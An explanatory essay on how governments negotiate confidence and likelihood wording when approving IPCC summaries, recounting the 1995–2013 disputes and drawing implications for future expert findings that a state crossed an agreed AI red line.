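# How governments negotiate confidence wording when they approve expert findings, and what that implies for AI breach findings

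## What do confidence terms mean, and what do governments approve?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. Its reports use terms such as "very likely" and "high confidence" to grade findings, and governments go through each report's summary sentence by sentence before publication. At one such session in Brussels in April 2007, the scientists' draft expressed "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia wanted "high confidence" instead, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of the meeting, *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007).

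The same dispute could arise over AI if states agree to prohibit some AI behaviour or use (an "AI red line") and experts later report, with a stated level of confidence, that a named party crossed it. The accused government would have reason to want a weaker confidence term, and its rivals a stronger one. If governments had to approve the text, either side could press for a change that the evidence did not support.

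The room for that kind of pressure depends partly on what the terms mean, since a weaker word is easier to concede on some scales than on others. It also depends on which document governments have to agree on, and how closely they have to agree.

### Likelihood terms

A likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities, while a confidence level describes how well the evidence supports a judgement. People can assign the same probability with different levels of confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and counted the heads can say with very high confidence that the probability of heads is about 50%. Someone who picks up a bent coin for the first time might also guess 50%, but with low confidence.

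*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven main likelihood terms, keeping the scale from the 2007 reports. US intelligence agencies have a different scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive covers the agencies' analysis in general, including National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the written judgements they issue together.

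| IPCC term | IPCC range | US intelligence term | US range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

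IPCC authors may use three more terms where they fit: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The US directive has a second set of words for the same seven ranges, such as "probable" for "likely", and discourages analysts from mixing the two sets.

The US scale appears to be current. ODNI has made two technical amendments to the directive since 2015, and neither concerned the scale's ranges. One was on annual training, and the other was on the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. A Federation of American Scientists (FAS) list of intelligence directives, saved in July 2026, still dated the directive January 2015.

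The same word therefore means different things in the two systems. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence estimate, but "about as likely as not", or at most "more likely than not", in an IPCC report. An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in an intelligence estimate, but at most "likely" in an IPCC report. The two meanings of "likely" overlap only between 66% and 80%. If a body reporting on AI breaches used these terms without saying whose ranges it meant, readers would have to guess, and those used to intelligence estimates would assume lower probabilities than those used to climate reports.

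Another difference is that the IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely", and "very likely" includes everything that is "virtually certain". The terms at the low end work the same way. The US ranges overlap only at their edges, so each probability has one term unless it falls exactly on a boundary, such as 80%, where either of two terms could apply.

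Suppose experts put the chance of something at 92%. An IPCC report could correctly call it "very likely" or "likely", because "likely" on that scale covers 66% to 100%. Replacing "very likely" with "likely" is a downgrade, meaning a change to a weaker term, and it leaves the sentence less informative but still true. In an intelligence estimate, the same edit would make the sentence false, because "likely" there stops at 80%. A delegation negotiating on the IPCC scale can therefore ask for the weaker word without asking the scientists to endorse an error, which makes the request easier to grant.

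Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to choose the language that conveys the most information, so using "likely" when a stronger term is justified departs from their guidance, even though the statement is true. Readers can't see the departure in the finished sentence, because "likely" looks the same whether the authors meant 70% or settled for it at 92%. Where there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full probability distribution or a numerical range, such as 90–95%, which would make a downgrade much harder to miss.

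### Confidence levels

When the delegations met in Brussels, the IPCC's confidence levels also had numbers attached. "Very high confidence" meant at least 9 chances in 10 that a finding was correct, and "high confidence" meant about 8 in 10. Striking out "very" would have roughly doubled the stated chance of error, from at most 1 in 10 to about 2 in 10. A "very likely" finding is also "likely", but these two confidence levels did not overlap, so authors who accepted "high" would have stated a different judgement from the one they had reached.

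The numbers also made confidence hard to distinguish from likelihood, because "very high confidence" and "very likely" both started at 9 in 10. In the IPCC's 2007 reports, the working group on physical science mostly used likelihood terms, and the group on the impacts of climate change used a combination of likelihood and confidence terms. The group on ways of limiting climate change used neither and described the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement in words. In an outside review in August 2010, the InterAcademy Council recommended, among other things, that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.

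Mastrandrea and colleagues then removed the numbers. Since 2010, authors have based the five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they also give a confidence level or a probability. If only one of the two is at the top of its scale, they do so when possible. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings.

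Confidence should increase with evidence and agreement, but the guidance sets no fixed conversion and allows different confidence levels for the same pair of ratings. No calculation can therefore settle whether a finding with robust evidence and high agreement deserves "high" or "very high" confidence. Authors instead explain their choice in a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and how they judged it. A government that disputes the level can say what is wrong with that account, rather than only setting its own judgment against the authors'.

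Under the 2010 guidance, authors should assign a likelihood term only when their confidence is "high" or "very high", and they may then omit the confidence level. So in a report that follows this guidance, "very likely" on its own implies a well-supported judgement as well as a high probability.

When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may omit both kinds of term and state the finding as fact. A sentence with no term may therefore be one that the authors consider beyond reasonable dispute, or one that lost its term in negotiation, as the Brussels sentence did.

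Intelligence agencies have had more difficulty with confidence than with likelihood. The US directive lists what an analyst's confidence may rest on: the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It does not define "high", "moderate" or "low", and a National Intelligence University paper (2024), which drew on information up to April 2019, found that agencies disagreed about the criteria as a result, although most agreed that there should be three levels. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also counted the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception by an adversary. "Moderate" appeared to have become the default for most products. Two agencies that attach different confidence levels to the same judgement may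 therefore disagree about the evidence or only be using different criteria.

Senior readers were confused too, particularly when a sentence gave both a probability and a confidence level, and the directive has forbidden that combination since 2015. The two ideas are still related when they appear in separate sentences. A National Intelligence University paper gave the example of an estimate that one invented country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, followed by a statement that confidence in this judgement is low. The paper called this nonsensical, and it is hard to see how a reader could use it, because thin evidence is a reason not to put a probability so close to 100%. The IPCC largely avoids the problem by requiring at least high confidence for likelihood terms.

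The 2010 guidance still seems to be in force for the IPCC's seventh assessment cycle, which began in 2023. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a steering committee's briefing paper for two workshops in February 2026, cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements and mentions no successor. Authors are already working on the new reports, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft from Working Group I, the physical science group, for 10 August to 2 October.

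The guidance has been in use for a long time, but not everyone is satisfied with it. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* cites criticism that authors applied it inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, proposes a way to apply it to studies of whether climate policies work. Mastrandrea is a co-author, but the paper has no official standing in the IPCC.

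### Approving, adopting and accepting

Governments negotiate only the confidence terms in an IPCC report's Summary for Policymakers (SPM), the short summary at the front. The IPCC (2013) defines the SPM in its report procedures as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". A small team drafts it, usually the scientists who coordinate the chapters and some of the other lead authors. The traceable accounts are in the underlying report, which consists of the chapters.

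The IPCC's rules use three words for endorsement that sound interchangeable in ordinary English:

- To *approve* a text is to discuss it line by line until the governments agree on it. This is the procedure for SPMs, and it is the only one of the three in which a delegation can hold up a sentence over the word "very".
- To *adopt* a text is to go through it section by section. Governments do this with the longer part of a Synthesis Report, which draws together the findings of the other reports in a cycle. They take roughly a page or less at a time.
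- To *accept* a report is to agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, without going through the lines. Governments accept the full reports of the working groups in this way.

The procedures make the lead authors responsible for the content of the chapters, and the cover of an accepted report must state that governments have "not approved [it] in detail". According to the procedures, the chapters get lighter treatment because their volume and technical detail limit how much a meeting can change. An IPCC factsheet (2024) says that governments discuss the SPM line by line to make its statements as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible, and that the authors' presence keeps any changes consistent with the report and scientifically sound. The Brussels session is one test of whether the process works as intended.

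Each working group approves its own SPM line by line, in a session open to all governments. The full Panel of 195 member governments must then accept the SPM. The Panel can record substantial disagreements but cannot change the text, so confidence terms cannot be altered, removed or restored after the working group session.

Approving the SPM can lead to changes in the chapters, even though governments only "accept" those. An approved SPM is supposed to be consistent with the full report, and the coordinating lead authors are there to check that it is. But the rules also allow changes to the chapters where consistency with the SPM requires them, which people in the IPCC call "trickle-back". The lead authors have to list such changes in writing, but a weaker term agreed in the summary could in principle reach the chapter too.

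Authors and governments therefore share responsibility for the grade. The IPCC briefing paper states that authors make the judgements behind confidence statements, and it describes line-by-line approval as negotiation. The authors' judgement stands in the chapters unless the report has to change to match the SPM. In the SPM, that judgement appears only in words the governments in the room will agree to.

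These rules could change before governments next use them on a major report. The IPCC is supposed to review its procedures every five years. The last major revision was in 2010–2011, and the briefing paper describes a review as due. The approval dates for the next assessment reports are also unsettled. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that countries had agreed on a budget for the coming year but had again put off deciding the publication dates.

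## How does a sentence get through line-by-line approval?

Suppose a draft summary contains the sentence "Climate change has very likely made floods in this region more frequent", and one government wants "likely" instead. Whether the authors keep "very" depends on how many other governments support the change, how much time is left and what the authors will accept.

### From draft to gavel

By convention, two authors from each chapter join the team that drafts the summary, according to Hughes's *The Politics of Approval*, which draws on interviews with participants and observation of the sessions. Governments elect two co-chairs to lead the working group. The co-chairs look for authors who can explain a finding clearly to non-specialists, because those authors will have to defend it later.

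Governments comment on the draft in writing twice before they meet. Many of their comments are about structure, jargon or inconsistencies with the previous report, but the authors can also use them to anticipate disputes. *Governmental Approval*, which draws on De Pryck's observations of IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, describes how the authors check that they can defend each statement and try to avoid wording that some government will never accept. They sometimes censor themselves, but they may also keep a statement and prepare to argue for it. If they change "very likely" to "likely" at this stage, the plenary won't debate the change.

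The authors have roughly two weeks to redraft after the last comments arrive, and governments often receive the new draft only a day or even an hour before the session opens. Co-chairs think carefully about when to release it, because delegations that get it early have time to build strong positions, but those that get it late can spend the first morning complaining that they have not had time to read it.

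In the plenary, staff project the sentence on a screen. The authors sit on the podium with the chair and explain the evidence for it. If no delegation asks to speak, the sentence is agreed. A delegation that wants the sentence to say "likely" has to argue for the word on accepted grounds, such as scientific accuracy, clarity, balance or consistency with the rules. The chair presses for specific wording, and the authors say whether it fits the chapter.

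If that discussion fails, the next step in De Pryck's flowchart of the process depends on how many delegations are still unhappy. If only a few are, the chair usually sends them into a huddle, an informal meeting at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, which has scheduled meetings in its own room and can run over several days. Two delegates chair the group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they are supposed to stay neutral.

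Authors and delegates settle much of the wording in these smaller meetings. Authors may leave the room to check the literature or call colleagues from the chapter, while delegates send photographs of the proposed text to their capitals or telephone a minister. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped draft the 2014 summary on limiting climate change, recalled that delegates were open there about protecting their positions in other climate negotiations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin names countries when it reports on plenary debates, but not when it reports on IPCC huddles and contact groups. An outside reader may therefore learn who first objected to "very likely" but not who insisted on the final "likely".

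The new wording then goes back to the plenary, where any delegation can reopen it, even one that did not attend the smaller meeting. Delegations sometimes do this to delay, but small ones also have trouble attending every meeting because several groups often meet at once. When no one else asks to speak, the chair brings down the gavel and the sentence stands. Approval requires only that no one is still objecting, so a delegation can let a sentence pass without agreeing with it.

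### Who holds which power

Delegations, authors and co-chairs each have some control over the sentence. Only part of that control comes from the IPCC procedures, and the rest comes from custom.

| | Written rule | Custom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegations | The working group must agree the summary line by line, using its "best endeavours" to reach consensus | One delegation can hold up a sentence for as long as it keeps objecting |
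| Authors | Coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" on consistency with the full report | Authors judge whether a proposed change fits the chapter |
| Co-chairs | They are responsible for the first and revised drafts of the summary | They set the order and pace of the session and choose between a huddle and a contact group |

The sections of the procedures on approving summaries mention neither huddles nor contact groups.

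The written rule gives delegations less than a veto, although people often describe their power as one. Under the 1991 version, which Hughes quotes, governments that cannot reach consensus explain their differing views and have them recorded on request. So a sentence can in principle be approved despite an objection. Any delegation can block a sentence for a while, but De Pryck's flowchart suggests that removing it takes many. If only a few delegations are still dissatisfied at the end, the IPCC notes their disagreement, and if many are, it deletes the sentence.

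The authors, by contrast, have more power in practice than on paper. Formally, they must be consulted, but their consent is not required. But according to De Pryck, governments generally cannot change a statement without the authors' agreement, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did. Even so, the authors come under strong pressure to compromise.

The authors judge whether proposed wording is consistent with the chapter, which protects some findings better than others. They can refuse a delegation's wording if it contradicts the chapter. It is harder to refuse "likely" when the chapter uses "very likely", because the weaker term is less informative but still true.

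Co-chairs have the most influence through how they manage time. Experienced ones told Hughes that they go slowly at first to earn the delegates' trust, then draw on it later, when everyone is tired and wants to finish. It is not unusual for a session to still be stuck on the opening paragraphs at the end of its second day. Delegations can also use time to their advantage, by objecting repeatedly or reopening passages that seemed settled. They have more leverage when the hardest passages are left until last, as they were at the 2007 Brussels session, which ran through the night into an extra day.

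### Ways out of deadlock

Hughes found that government interventions usually led to substituted words or reordered sentences. These changes sometimes made the text clearer, but on politically sensitive points the compromise could be vaguer than the draft.

When governments cannot agree on wording, the IPCC can record the disagreement in the summary, for example in a footnote. Governments dislike this option because the summary is the part of the report that ministers and journalists read, and a footnote would show them which country disagreed. The footnote could also be awkward in the UN climate negotiations, where governments generally expect one another not to dispute a summary they have approved.

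A government may drop an objection to avoid being named in a footnote. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia missed a side meeting and then objected in plenary to the text agreed there. The lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, and the head of the Saudi delegation, Mohammad Al-Sabban, replied that an author's job was to serve the world's governments and not to have an independent opinion. No other country supported the objection, and Saudi Arabia withdrew it rather than be the only one named.

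Governments that want their dissent on record usually ask for a reservation in the report of the meeting, which far fewer people read than the approved summary. The United States did this in 2018, after approving the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. It stated that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

Governments disagree about how much those meeting reports should reveal. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, Germany, France and Belgium complained that the drafts did not identify speakers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Saudi Arabia opposed counting the speakers on each side, arguing that every member's view carries equal weight, and suggested identifying speakers only as coming from developed or developing countries. India said that numbers do not matter in a body that works by consensus, though it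 would accept verbatim transcripts. The Panel put off approving the reports of three past sessions.

The last option is to delete the passage. In 2014, governments disagreed over whether the summary on limiting climate change should present emissions by country income group. Some feared that the grouping would influence negotiations on a new climate treaty. A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement, and the summary lost four figures and all the related paragraphs. The authors published the figures in the journal *Science*, but the summary still omits them.

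Authors have sometimes prevented a deletion by threatening to leave. John Broome, a philosopher and lead author, recalled that governments came close to cutting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report. The authors threatened to resign, which in Broome's account "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day after mediation. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits the authors' general position. They have no formal veto, but governments need them because a summary disowned by its own authors would be worth little. Authors would find it much harder to threaten resignation over a single word such as "very".

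### When the chapters change to match the summary

The "trickle-back" rule allows authors to change the chapters to match the approved summary. This is sensible when a delegation finds a real error and the authors agree, because the error should be corrected in both the summary and the chapters.

The rule matters more for confidence levels than for likelihood terms. A chapter can keep "very likely" when the summary has only "likely", but a report that gave the same finding "very high confidence" in one place and "high confidence" in another would look inconsistent. The authors could resolve this by lowering the grade in the chapter. The passage explaining their judgement would then describe evidence they had thought deserved a higher grade, but that grade would no longer appear in the published report.

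An attentive reader could still find out from the authors' written list of changes. The IPCC must also publish the drafts it sent out for formal review, with the comments and the authors' responses, as soon as possible after acceptance. This duty does not expressly cover the later redraft that authors bring to the session. Without that redraft, a reader who compares the last review draft with the approved summary can see that a term became weaker, but not whether the authors changed it beforehand or delegates negotiated it in the room.

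For a Synthesis Report, the adjustment happens during the session. Governments provisionally approve the summary, then they and the authors note where the longer report has to change. The authors revise that report and bring it back for adoption.

### Who takes part

On average, 111 governments have attended the session that approves a Synthesis Report's summary, each with about 2.5 delegates. But of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions Hughes examined, 104 sent a single delegate. One person cannot sit in the plenary and a contact group at the same time, or follow several groups through the night. When the March 2023 session on the latest Synthesis Report overran, some small delegations left before the end.

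A few delegations make most of the interventions. Hughes counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each government in its summaries of the three working group approvals of 2021 and 2022. The European Union and its member states accounted for 24% of the interventions, India for 15%, Saudi Arabia for 11% and the United States for 9%, or 59% in total. Only about 30 countries took part regularly.

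Staff numbers do not fully explain this. Japan has had the largest delegations on average but has spoken much less than India, whose delegations have usually been small. Experience helps, since long-serving delegates know the rules and remember which compromises worked. Three Caribbean states, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago, together made 6% of the interventions, often in support of the authors. Countries with shared interests can also divide the meetings among themselves. Counts of interventions are an imperfect guide to influence, because a delegation that speaks often may be asking for clarification or losing the argument.

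Online sessions save travel but can exclude people in other ways. The last three working group approvals were held online, over two weeks each. Before a virtual meeting of the Panel in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for its *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting, that fewer than 10 managed to take part. That meeting was about money and scheduling, but in a line-by-line approval, a delegation that gets disconnected misses its chance to object.

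### The next approval session

Governments have been unable to agree on when they will next approve the main reports. One group wants all three working group reports finished in time for the 2028 global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress on climate change. The other wants at least one to come later. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among its most vocal members, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in 2025 that one argument for a slower schedule is that governments need more time to review the reports before approving them. Both groups say their approach would do more to include developing countries.

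The Addis Ababa session was the sixth in a row to end without agreement. It did reduce the possible schedules to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists as follows:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
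| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The first of these summaries would therefore come up for approval in April or May 2028 under any of the options. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that finishing all three reports in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. The Panel agreed only a partial budget in December, and the schedule must now wait for a March meeting in Singapore, so options 1 and 4 look doubtful. Another summary may come up sooner, because the IPCC is also preparing a special report on cities, originally planned for early 2027.

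The United States may be absent from the next approval sessions. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the IPCC among the bodies the country is to leave. US officials had already missed two plenaries in 2025, the first absences since the IPCC's founding in 1988. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal, the US government will, as things stand, have no say over the wording of the next reports, although 55 of their authors work at US institutions.

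The United States could return before the approval sessions, where a sentence passes if no government objects. The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, so a later administration could send a delegation again. Under options 2 and 3, at least one of the three approval sessions would take place after the next US president takes office in January 2029.

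## What happened when delegations disputed a confidence term?

### Madrid, 1995

In November 1995, governments meeting in Madrid argued about which adjective the IPCC's summary on climate science should use for human influence on the climate. The IPCC had no scale of likelihood terms yet, so the summary had to use ordinary words. The authors favoured "appreciable", but Saudi Arabia, among others, thought that was too strong. The approved sentence says that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

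"Discernible" is the weaker word, because scientists can discern an effect that is still small. But neither word had a number attached, so nobody can say how much the authors conceded. Strictly speaking, the adjective described the size of the influence, while the phrase "the balance of evidence suggests" expressed the confidence.

A bigger dispute followed over Chapter 8, which set out the evidence for the sentence. Santer, its lead author, revised the chapter after the meeting to take account of comments and match the summary. In June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, claimed in the *Wall Street Journal* that the changes had removed expressions of doubt. Santer and his colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules required the revisions and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

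### Paris, January 2007

By 2007 the IPCC did have a scale. The draft summary on physical science said that the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the observed rise in global temperature. The previous report, in 2001, had said only "likely".

China and Saudi Arabia suggested "likely" or "increasingly" very likely, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Session of the IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2007), whose reporters followed the plenary. "Likely" would still have been true, but it would have returned the summary to the grade used in 2001, and readers would have missed the main change from six years of research.

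The authors and fourteen countries, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and Argentina, opposed the request. The United States urged delegates not to redo the assessment in the underlying report. Belgium reminded delegates that the document was a summary "for" policymakers, not "by" them. Australia and co-chair Susan Solomon pointed out that a footnote could record a single country's disagreement. Colombia suggested a footnote restating the definition of "very likely" and China asked for a reference to uncertainty in the models.

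Delegates settled on keeping "very likely" and adding a footnote saying that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies". The footnote named no dissenting country, and it did not lower the probability because it is true of any scientific judgement. It may still have affected readers, who could reasonably wonder why this finding needed the reminder.

A dispute over the sun's effect on the climate ended differently. The draft said that the radiative forcing (change in the Earth's energy balance) from human activities was "likely" at least five times as large as that from changes in the sun. China and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the comparison, arguing that the confidence levels of the two estimates could not be compared. The United Kingdom, France, Germany and New Zealand wanted to keep it, and the United States said that the solar data had been extremely good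 since satellite measurements began.

Japan asked why the draft said five times and not ten, since the best estimates were 1.6 and 0.12 watts per square metre, a ratio of about 13. The authors replied that they had chosen five because of the error bars. The claim was therefore already much weaker than the central estimates would suggest, but a contact group still failed to agree on it. Late on the last night, delegates accepted Solomon's proposal to remove the comparison. The summary still had a figure showing the separate forcings, so readers could make the comparison themselves, but without the authors' judgement of how far to trust it.

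Countries also asked for a weaker term when they thought the draft understated a risk. The draft said the ocean circulation that carries warm water north through the Atlantic was "very unlikely" to undergo a large, abrupt change this century. Germany wanted "unlikely", because many studies left out meltwater from Greenland. The new wording would have raised the upper limit on the stated risk from 10% to 33%. The authors explained that they put the chance well below 10%, and "very unlikely" stayed.

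Delegates can also weaken a finding without changing its confidence term. In the Paris draft, satellite records suggested a global trend towards more intense tropical cyclones. The United States, the Netherlands and the Philippines thought this was too strong, while Germany and Kenya deferred to the authors. The final text described an increase only in the North Atlantic, where both sides accepted that the evidence was robust.

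### Brussels, April 2007

Two months later, a different working group met in Brussels to approve the summary on the impacts of climate change. China and Saudi Arabia wanted to strike "very" from a bold header, which said that regional climate changes, particularly rising temperatures, were affecting many natural systems on all continents and in some oceans.

France, Austria, Belgium, the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, Canada and others wanted to keep "very high confidence", the level the authors had assigned. The United Kingdom then proposed a likelihood term, "very likely", instead, but China opposed that too. Both terms started at 9 chances in 10 at the time, so the switch would have changed the kind of statement but not the number.

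The header went to a contact group chaired by Belgium and Sudan. The authors repeated that they had very high confidence in it because several independent lines of evidence pointed the same way. Each line deserved "high confidence" by itself, they said, and the combined evidence justified a much higher level.

The contact group did not settle the matter, and the header came back to the plenary early on Friday morning, after the session was due to end. The authors went through the scientific basis again. China said that scientists in its delegation disagreed and, with Saudi Arabia's support, continued to oppose "very high". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not report which part of the evidence those scientists disputed, so it is hard to judge the strength of their objection.

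The authors then said that if the governments removed "very", a footnote should state that the authors disagreed with the statement and had very high confidence in the finding. They said it was unprecedented in the IPCC for a government to question sound and widely used methods and then the work of the lead authors, and they asked for a formal protest to be recorded.

When delegates returned to the header at the end of the meeting, the United States suggested deleting the confidence level and keeping the rest of the sentence. Japan wanted a footnote giving the authors' view that the statement deserved very high confidence, and the authors strongly supported this. The final text had neither a confidence level nor a footnote.

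It isn't clear which side won. China and Saudi Arabia got "very high" removed, but they did not get it replaced with "high". The authors did not have to endorse a level they thought was wrong, and the remaining sentence stated without qualification that natural systems were being affected. It also referred to "most oceans", where the draft had said "some", so it could be read as a stronger claim than the draft. But readers could not learn from it how sure the authors had been, or that two governments had objected to their saying so.

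The result also shows that a small minority can prevail when time is short. De Pryck's flowchart suggests that the IPCC records the disagreement when only a few delegations hold out, but here two were enough to remove the confidence level. In the same session, the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted to cut a section listing the systems, sectors and regions that climate change was likely to affect most. The United States said it had no problem with the substance, but that other sections covered it and there was no time to discuss it. The section was cut, even though at least eight countries objected and France complained about removing text at the request of one or two delegations.

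### Were the authors right to combine the evidence?

Readers can test the authors' argument in Brussels with some arithmetic, because "high confidence" then meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, or odds of 4 to 1 in favor.

Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether climate change is affecting natural systems. Then they see a line of evidence that would be four times as probable if the finding were true as it would be if the finding were false. Their odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80%. If two more lines are equally strong and independent, each multiplies the odds by four again:

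4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. Two such lines would give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. So three findings with "high confidence" can together support one with "very high confidence", as the authors said.

The calculation makes several assumptions, including one about the starting odds. Someone who began at 10 to 1 against the finding would end at 6.4 to 1 in favor, or about 86%, which is short of "very high". The calculation also assumes that nobody has left out evidence against the finding.

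Independence matters most. Lines of evidence are independent if one being misleading doesn't make the others more likely to be misleading too. Records of melting glaciers, river flows and birds' nesting dates come from different instruments and different researchers, but they could still share a problem, such as scientists being more likely to publish changes that fit a warming trend. If the three lines overlap completely, they count as one, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If they overlap partly, the second might only double the odds and the third multiply them by 1.5, giving 12 to 1, or 92%. Slightly more overlap would bring the total below the 90% needed for "very high confidence".

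The lines must also support the same claim. If three effects each have an independent 80% chance of being real, the statement that all three are occurring has about a 51% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| How the three lines are related | Chance that the finding is true |
| --- | --- |
| They support one claim and are independent | 98% |
| They support one claim and partly overlap | 92% |
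| They support one claim and overlap completely | 80% |
| They support three separate claims, all of which must be true | 51% |

The Brussels header was closer to the top of this table than the bottom. Its claim that "many" natural systems were being affected could be true even if the evidence for one of them turned out to be wrong. Its weak point was how far the lines of evidence overlapped. China, Australia, the United States and others raised a related question about another finding, on whether changes in physical and biological systems were consistent with warming. They questioned how the authors had chosen the data. The authors explained the process, and delegates added a footnote describing how the authors had selected 29,000 data series from about 80,000 in 577 studies. Such a footnote helps readers judge the evidence for themselves, which dropping "very" from the header would not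 have done.

Authors could not do this calculation today, because confidence levels no longer have numbers. They would have to argue in words that their lines of evidence were independent, and a delegation could dispute this in words too.

### Other terms disputed in Brussels

The argument about combining evidence also came up over marine and freshwater life, with the opposite result. The draft's opening sentence had "very high confidence", and three examples followed it. China pointed out that two of the three had only "high confidence" and asked what justified the higher level. Australia said it was better to err on the conservative side so that the IPCC would not seem to have overstated its confidence. The working group agreed to "high confidence".

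This was an open downgrade, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions no protest from the authors. China's question was fair. If the opening sentence only summarised the examples, it should not have had a higher confidence level than most of them. If the examples were separate evidence for a single claim, the authors could have used the same defence as they did for the header.

On rivers and other hydrological systems, the United States wanted the text to refer to "emerging evidence", while Austria, Norway and others preferred the draft's "high confidence". The working group included both phrases. They can be consistent, since new evidence can be strong, but readers might trust the finding less than if they saw only "high confidence".

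The United States also questioned a likelihood statement about climate change impeding the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2015. A lead author replied that some projections existed. The final text read that climate change "could impede" the goals. "Could" has no range on any IPCC scale, and it would be accurate whether the probability was 5% or 95%. Delegates dropped the confidence level from a sentence on Himalayan glaciers after India asked for "medium" and Saudi Arabia questioned the draft's level.

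### Stockholm, September 2013

The next summary on physical science opened its section on observed changes by calling the warming of the climate system "unequivocal", the word delegates in Paris had chosen over "evident" in 2007. The headline also described many of the changes since the 1950s as "unprecedented" over decades to millennia.

Saudi Arabia called the statement "alarmist", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of IPCC Working Group I (WGI)* (2013). The Saudi delegation wanted to qualify both words, start from 1850 and mention that warming had slowed over the past 15 years. Germany replied that the 2007 report had reached almost the same conclusion, and at least eleven other countries supported the draft. After some discussion, Saudi Arabia accepted the headline unchanged.

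The finding on human causation went up another grade, to "extremely likely", which means at least 95%. The Bulletin's account of the debate on that section mentions no objection to the term. Saudi Arabia opposed a sentence saying that the evidence for human influence had grown since 2007, but that sentence went in as well.

Saudi Arabia had more success with the slowdown in warming. It wanted the summary to include a point from the report's longer Technical Summary, that climate models had overestimated the warming trend. The authors advised against it, saying that the research was inconclusive and that the overestimate was not statistically significant and was too small to explain the slowdown. Switzerland suggested including the point with a confidence level, and Germany questioned whether the language was adequate. The plenary added a sentence about overestimates in some models.

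The next morning, Germany and the United Kingdom said that nobody had noted their objections. Saudi Arabia, supported by Sudan, warned against reopening agreed text, and the sentence stayed. The authors usually defend their text by arguing that a change does not fit the underlying report, but that was not much use here because the point came from their own Technical Summary. They could only argue that the point was not important or certain enough for the short version, and governments have a better claim to a say in that judgement.

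A dispute about the word "likely" produced a more informative text. The draft dealt with how much carbon dioxide the world could emit and still be "likely" to keep the resulting warming below 2°C. It put the limit at 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Japan questioned the use of "likely", and the authors offered to explain that it meant a probability of 66% or more. The United States warned against language that might seem to prescribe a policy. An informal group then replaced the single term with three probabilities:

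| Chance of staying below 2°C | Limit on total emissions (billion tonnes of carbon) |
| --- | --- |
| More than 33% | about 1,560 |
| More than 50% | about 1,210 |
| More than 66% | about 1,000 |

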